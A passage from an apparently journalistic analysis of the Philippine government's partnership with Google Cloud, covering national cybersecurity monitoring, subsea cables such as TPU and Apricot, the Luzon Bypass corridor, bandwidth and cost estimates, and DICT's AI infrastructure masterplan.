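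Each agency should therefore keep its own copy of recent logs and enough local protection to block an account when the NSOC is unreachable. A second site would also help. South Korea's aid agency is paying $25.6 million for a National Cyber Security Center, which Manila Bulletin (2026) described as the future main hub for monitoring threats and responding to incidents. Its main building will be in Valenzuela, Metro Manila, with a backup in Ilocos Norte, in the far north of Luzon, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Work starts on Korea-funded P1.5-B National Cybersecurity Center in Valenzuela* (2026).

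The new centre's duties sound much like the NSOC's. The alliance gets a backup if DICT moves the NSOC there, but if DICT runs two separate hubs, an agency that detects a suspicious login may not know which one to call.

### Google as supplier and guard

Many agencies could end up relying on Google for email, AI agents and the detection of attacks on both. This has practical advantages, since Google knows its own products well and their logs should be easy to feed into Cybershield. But an agency that lost access to Google would lose its attack detection along with its email and AI agents.

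Google would also have a conflict of interest after some attacks. If hackers got in through a flaw in Workspace, Mandiant's investigators would have to explain how their employer's product had failed. They might well do so honestly, but the agency should be able to hire someone else to investigate. Agencies can also reduce their dependence on Google by writing their detection rules in an open format, such as Sigma, that other companies' monitoring software can use.

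### Alerts that nobody answers

The biggest obstacle is probably that agencies don't respond to warnings. DICT began scanning government systems for weaknesses in December 2023, without asking permission, and told agencies what it found the next day. By April 2024, it had found more than 30,000 weaknesses at over 800 agencies. Chi reported that only 55 of the 388 agencies DICT had recently contacted, or 14%, had responded. At that rate, only 13 of 90 alliance members would respond to a warning. Members have had training, so they should do better. But many of the 388 agencies had no one responsible for answering, and Cybershield would not change that.

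After the September attacks, DICT and the government's cybercrime centre gave agencies 24 hours to assess their risks and take urgent protective measures. DICT then ordered them to test their security at least once a year, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders annual security testing for gov’t IT systems* (2026). An annual test helps find old software but would usually miss an intruder who stays for a month.

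DICT also reorganised its leadership in October, putting undersecretary Leandro Angelo Aguirre, a lawyer, in charge of cybersecurity (Newsbytes.PH's *DICT chief names lawyer as cybersecurity usec amid reorganization* (2026)). He may soon lose some of the job's powers, because a bill to create a separate National Cybersecurity Agency passed its second reading in the House of Representatives on 28 July, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Bill creating National Cybersecurity Agency clears 2nd reading* (2026). Acedillo supports the idea as long as the new agency does not report to DICT, because he thinks cyber defence needs the power to compel other agencies to cooperate. That power would help when an agency ignores a ticket, but it would not fix a lack of staff to read tickets.

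Aguirre could run a drill to find out which problem is more common. The NSOC could simulate a break-in at each member agency, at night and without telling the agency's staff the date. It would record how long its own analysts took to notice and how long the agency took to block the account. If the NSOC noticed within ten minutes but half the agencies took until the next afternoon, new funding should go to staff at those agencies rather than to more software.

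## What do the subsea cables have to do with the partnership?

Philippine agencies need subsea cables to use Gemini, but not specifically the two that DICT and Google Cloud highlighted in June. Gemini runs in large data centres, and Google does not appear to have one in the Philippines, so nearly every request has to cross the sea. Other cables can carry those requests. Bifrost, for example, has linked the Philippines to North America since October 2025, according to InsiderPH's *Converge ICT lights up first direct US subsea link through Bifrost system* (2025).

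### From Manila to a data centre and back

When a building official in Manila asks an AI agent for last month's pending permits, the office's internet provider carries the request over land to a coastal landing station, where it enters a subsea cable. The request might go to Taiwan or Singapore, where Google has data centres. The model works out what to look for, and if the permit database is in Manila, the agent has to send a query back across the sea and wait for the records before it can write an answer.

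Light travels through glass at about 200,000 kilometres per second. A round trip over a 1,200-kilometre route to Taiwan therefore takes at least 12 milliseconds, and one over a 12,000-kilometre route to California at least 120. If the model needs five seconds to write its answer, an official will not notice the difference. But an agent that queries a database in Manila 50 times in a row would wait at least six seconds in total on the California route, compared with 0.6 on the Taiwan route. The delay also matters for the spoken services DICT plans for citizens, because even short pauses make a conversation awkward.

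### TPU and Apricot

Google owns the Taiwan-Philippines-U.S. (TPU) cable, while Apricot belongs to a group of five companies. The table lists capacities in terabits per second (Tbps), each of which is enough for 200,000 high-definition video streams.

| | TPU | Apricot |
|---|---|---|
| Owners | Google | Google, Meta, PLDT, NTT and Chunghwa Telecom |
| Philippine landing points | Claveria, in northern Luzon | Baler, in eastern Luzon, and Digos, in Mindanao |
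| Other landing points | Taiwan, Guam and California | Taiwan, Japan, Guam, Indonesia and Singapore |
| Design capacity | 260 Tbps | 211 Tbps |
| First public | 2023 | 2021 |
| Status in December 2026 | In service since 23 May | Unfinished, due in 2027 |

The Japanese company NEC built TPU, and a subsidiary of the Philippine telecoms company Globe owns the station in Claveria, according to the Daily Tribune's *Country among biggest gainer from NEC cable bid* (2026). TPU had been working for a month when DICT and Google Cloud announced the partnership, based on the opening date in *Actions Taken Under Submarine Cable Landing License Act* (2026), a notice by the US telecoms regulator, the FCC. It opened about five months late, since Google had aimed for the end of 2025 (Talosig-Bartolome, 2024).

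The TPU extension goes to the Northern Mariana Islands rather than the Philippines, which the press release does not mention. The extension could still help Philippine users indirectly, because Google Cloud also plans a cable from those islands to Japan, which might serve as a backup route.

The press release is more misleading about Apricot. It says the cable "serves as a resilient path", but Apricot was not finished in June and does not appear to have opened since. The original completion date was 2024, Developing Telecoms reported. PLDT, the Philippine telecoms company that runs both of the cable's Philippine landing stations, had expected to activate it in 2026 but moved the date to 2027 because of permit problems in Indonesia, according to Manila Bulletin's *PLDT targets 2027 completion for Apricot submarine cable system*.

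Both projects predate the partnership by years, and their owners are paying for them. PLDT's investment in Apricot is $80 million, according to the *Inquirer*'s *With new submarine cable, PLDT boosts int'l data capacity by 33%*.

### Two cores in one strand

An ordinary optical fibre carries light through a single core, a thin channel in the middle of the glass. Multicore fibre has several cores in the same strand, each carrying its own data. TPU's version has two, which doubles the number of channels without making the cable thicker.

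This lowers the cost per bit because much of the cost of a subsea cable barely depends on the number of cores. That includes surveying the route, getting permits, making the protective layers and hiring a ship. Suppose a cable that carries 100 units of data costs $100 million, and a second core in every fibre doubles its capacity but raises the cost to $120 million. The cost per unit then falls from $1 million to $600,000. The saving is smaller if the special fibre is expensive, or if light leaking between the cores limits how much each can carry.

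Most of TPU's Philippine capacity does not benefit from multicore fibre. The Daily Tribune reported that the branch to Claveria has the equivalent of 20 fibre pairs (a pair has one fibre for each direction of data). Sixteen lead to the main cable towards California, and only the four that lead to Taiwan use multicore fibre. Those four could still be useful for Gemini, since Taiwan is much closer than California.

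### The Luzon Bypass Infrastructure

The Luzon Bypass Infrastructure is a 240-kilometre fibre corridor across Luzon, from Baler on the east coast to San Fernando on the west coast. It has a landing station at each end and four stations in between to strengthen the signal. It is meant to let the owners of international cables avoid the Luzon Strait, between the Philippines and Taiwan, where several cables have sometimes broken at once, according to OpenGov Asia. Data from the United States can come ashore at Baler, cross the island and continue by sea from San Fernando.

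The corridor began in 2017 as a project with Facebook, now Meta, a competitor of Google. The Bases Conversion and Development Authority (BCDA), a state body that redevelops former military bases, built it, and DICT is to operate it for 25 years. Meta may use it in return for giving the government 2 Tbps of capacity on Meta's own cable. BCDA first expected the corridor to be online by the end of 2019. Years later, the Philippine News Agency's *Luzon Bypass Infrastructure Project online by next year* reported that a DICT official said it would be online "next year" and would increase the government's internet capacity 50 times.

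Google is connected to the corridor through an older cable, the Pacific Light Cable Network, which it developed with Meta. The FCC's *Public Notice SCL00204S* shows that the cable was originally meant to land at both ends of the corridor and continue to Hong Kong. The licence application the FCC (2022) later acted on covered only the United States, Taiwan and the Philippines.

Linking TPU and Apricot to the corridor would take more work than the press release suggests. Apricot lands in Baler, so a short connection to the eastern station might be enough. But TPU lands in Claveria, more than 200 kilometres from either end of the corridor, and its data would have to travel most of that way over a commercial land network. DICT and Google Cloud did not say who would pay for that capacity.

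BusinessWorld's *BCDA, InfiniVAN ink agreement to maximize Luzon Bypass Infrastructure* (2026) reported that in March 2026 the telecoms company InfiniVAN leased the remaining space in the San Fernando station and part of the corridor's conduit. DICT also planned to lease unused fibre from a private provider as a backup for the corridor and to connect it to the government's National Fiber Backbone, according to Inquirer Plus. That connection would probably help public offices more than a link to TPU, because the backbone carries data to the rest of the country.

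### Internet by laser

The "air-laser" technology in the press release is probably what engineers call free-space optical communication. Two devices with a clear view of each other exchange data through a narrow beam of light. A provider could use a pair to connect a school across a river without laying a cable. Fog and heavy rain weaken the beam, so a school that needs a reliable connection in the typhoon season should also have a slower radio or satellite link.

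Google Cloud did not name a supplier. One possibility is Taara, which began as a project of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and became a separate company in 2025. Another is Singapore's Transcelestial, which makes similar equipment. Nothing in the announcement suggests that either is involved.

### How much bandwidth does an AI agent need?

Google Cloud wrote that the TPU cable can handle the "continuous, high-bandwidth bi-directional streams of data" that AI needs. This is a weak argument for connecting the cable to the partnership, because office AI mostly exchanges text. A thousand-word answer takes up about six kilobytes. If all 200,000 public servants in DICT's larger target sent a request in the same second, and each exchange came to 100 kilobytes with the surrounding web page, the traffic would be 160 gigabits per second, or 0.06% of the cable's capacity.

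Even the fertiliser brief would add little traffic to the cables. The agents preparing it read hundreds of web pages, but presumably from Google's data centre, so only the finished report has to reach Manila.

Uploading old records involves much more data, but the bottleneck is usually the office's own connection. Uploading one terabyte of scanned permits over a town's 100-megabit-per-second line takes about 22 hours, regardless of the subsea cable's capacity.

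The country as a whole does need more capacity, mainly for other uses. Video, cloud backups and data centres that serve foreign customers all move far more data than a permit search. AI may also add more traffic per user than the small files suggest, because providers cannot easily store its answers locally. Google keeps copies of popular content in 11 Philippine cities, according to Analysys Mason's *The Philippines country report* (2022). A popular video may therefore cross the sea once and then reach thousands of viewers, while each new answer from Gemini has to cross it separately.

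### Backup routes

A government office benefits more from a second cable route than from more capacity on the first. If a cable is out of service 1% of the time, an office that relies on it alone loses access to its AI agents for 3.65 days a year. Adding a second cable that fails equally often but independently would cut that to about 53 minutes a year. The benefit is smaller if one earthquake can break both cables, or if both depend on the same landing station.

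Once Apricot opens, it could back up TPU. TPU's Philippine branch passes through the Luzon Strait, which the Luzon Bypass was meant to avoid. Apricot runs east of the archipelago and avoids both the earthquake-prone strait and the disputed South China Sea, according to TelecomTV's *PLDT splashes out on key subsea cable routes*. It would also give PLDT a backup connection between Luzon and Mindanao.

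A fault that interrupted traffic between the Philippines and Singapore on 2 October 2026 showed the value of having other routes. The provider Converge moved its traffic to other cables, and PLDT and Globe had restored normal service by 4 October, according to Newsbytes.PH's *Internet services normalize after PH-Singapore cable cut* (2026). PLDT called it a cable cut, but Globe said service returned after the Philippine landing station reactivated the system, and Globe was still looking for the exact fault. A ship usually takes longer than two days to find and repair a broken cable, so the problem may have been on land.

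After the fault, a technology executive called for more cables, landing stations that are further apart, and better protection, in Newsbytes.PH's *PH needs more undersea cables, not just faster Internet* (2026). Several cables are coming without help from the partnership. Pham's *Globe invests in three subsea cables to strengthen Philippine connectivity* reports that Globe is investing in three other systems, one of which, Candle, would have more than twice TPU's capacity. Protection is partly a diplomatic problem. gCaptain's *Philippines Exploring Deeper Cooperation with Taiwan to Protect Undersea Cables* (2026) reported that the Philippines was considering closer cooperation with Taiwan in October, although it does not recognise Taiwan's government.

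None of this helps when a local cable is cut. In May 2026, parts of Metro Manila lost mobile and internet service after a drainage crew dug through Globe's underground fibre, according to the *Inquirer*'s *Globe restores Metro Manila services after outage*. An agency that wants its agents to keep working should therefore buy a second connection that leaves the building by a different route before it plans for subsea cable breaks in the Luzon Strait.

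### Do the savings reach users?

Google Cloud expects the TPU cable to bring "more affordable cloud connectivity". Analysys Mason's study, to which Google contributed, forecast that Google's network investments would cut the wholesale price of international internet access by at least 30% by 2026. A lower wholesale price has only a small effect on a customer's bill if most of the provider's costs are domestic. For example, if international capacity makes up 10% of a provider's costs, a 30% discount on it saves 3%. If the provider passed on all of that saving, a monthly bill of ₱2,000 would fall by ₱60.

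Domestic connections are expensive because the country has more than 7,000 islands. Globe, PLDT and Converge proposed a $500 million undersea network to connect places within the Philippines, according to Telecompaper's *Globe, PLDT, Converge plan USD 500 million undersea fiber optic network deployment*. The World Bank approved about $287 million for a project to improve connections, particularly in remote areas, according to the International Trade Administration's *Philippines Digital Infrastructure*. The Konektadong Pinoy Act is also meant to open the data transmission market to more competitors, as Mendoza (2026) reported in *PTS'26*. These measures are more likely than the TPU cable to lower the price of internet access in a provincial town hall.

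### More free Wi-Fi?

Google Cloud did not explain how linking the cables to the Luzon Bypass would free DICT's resources for Free Wi-Fi for All, its programme of internet access in public places. The most likely explanation is that DICT would spend less on carrying data and use the savings for new access points.

The new cables would probably save DICT little. Suppose an access point costs ₱10,000 a month, including ₱1,000 for international capacity, and the cables cut that ₱1,000 by 30%. DICT would save ₱300 a month per access point and need the savings from about 32 of them to run one more. If all 22,916 access points in DICT's 2026 budget target had these costs, the savings could pay for about 700 more, an increase of 3%.

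DICT may not be short of international capacity. Pampanga News Now reported that DICT and BCDA planned to make full use of the 2 Tbps from Meta. If that were divided among 22,916 access points, each would get 87 megabits per second with all of them in use at once. It is harder to get the capacity from the coast to a school in the mountains, and then to pay for electricity and repairs there.

### The AI infrastructure roadmap

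DICT has a much larger plan that could reduce the need to send AI requests abroad. It developed the Philippine AI+ Infrastructure Masterplan 2026–2033 with the Asian Development Bank and launched it on 8 September 2026, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT rolls out 8-year AI infra roadmap, eyes $34.4-billion investments* (2026). A cabinet committee had approved the plan on 3 June, before DICT and Google Cloud announced the partnership.

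About $18.2 billion of the plan's $34.4 billion comes from existing connectivity and energy projects, according to the *Inquirer*'s *PH sets $34-B plan to catch up in AI race*. DICT hopes to get the new money from private companies (about $10 billion) and public funds ($6.3 billion).

The largest item is $14.6 billion for AI computing and data centres, whose capacity is to grow from 50 megawatts to 1.5 gigawatts by 2033. The main site would be the corridor between Clark and Bataan, northwest of Manila, with others elsewhere on Luzon and later in the Visayas and Mindanao. Henry Aguda, then DICT secretary, said two large US cloud companies, which he did not name, were considering about 200 megawatts each over five years. If built, that capacity would provide just over a quarter of the target.

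DICT's record with such targets is a reason for caution. It had earlier aimed for 1 gigawatt of large data centres by 2026, according to Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *Philippines targets 1 GW hyperscale data center capacity by 2026*. It also planned to spend ₱7.5 billion (about $120 million) over three years on nine data centres of its own, to keep more data in the country. That is less than 1% of what the new plan sets aside for AI computing and data centres, so those nine would be more useful for storing government files than for running the largest models.

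Electricity may be the biggest obstacle. The law firm White & Case blames high power prices and an unreliable grid, among other things, for the slow growth of Philippine data centres. If 1.5 gigawatts of data centres ran at 80% of capacity, they would use about 10.5 billion kilowatt-hours a year, and each extra US cent per kilowatt-hour would cost their owners about $105 million a year. An investor could avoid that cost by building in a country with cheaper power and serving Filipino customers by subsea cable.

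*Philippines maps nationwide AI infrastructure push as power constraints loom* (Galvez, 2026) describes a plan for the AI data centres to get 40% of their power from renewable sources by 2033, with natural gas filling the gap in the near term and nuclear power as a later option. Gas plants can run at night, when solar panels cannot, but they would expose the data centres to changes in fuel prices.

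A local data centre would keep a permit search inside the country only if Google ran Gemini there. Running it there could also make it easier to comply with the rules on where agencies may process Confidential data. Google does not appear to have announced a plan to do this. Until Gemini runs locally, the building official's questions could still go to Taiwan or Singapore, even if the roadmap gives the Philippines thirty times as much AI computing power.
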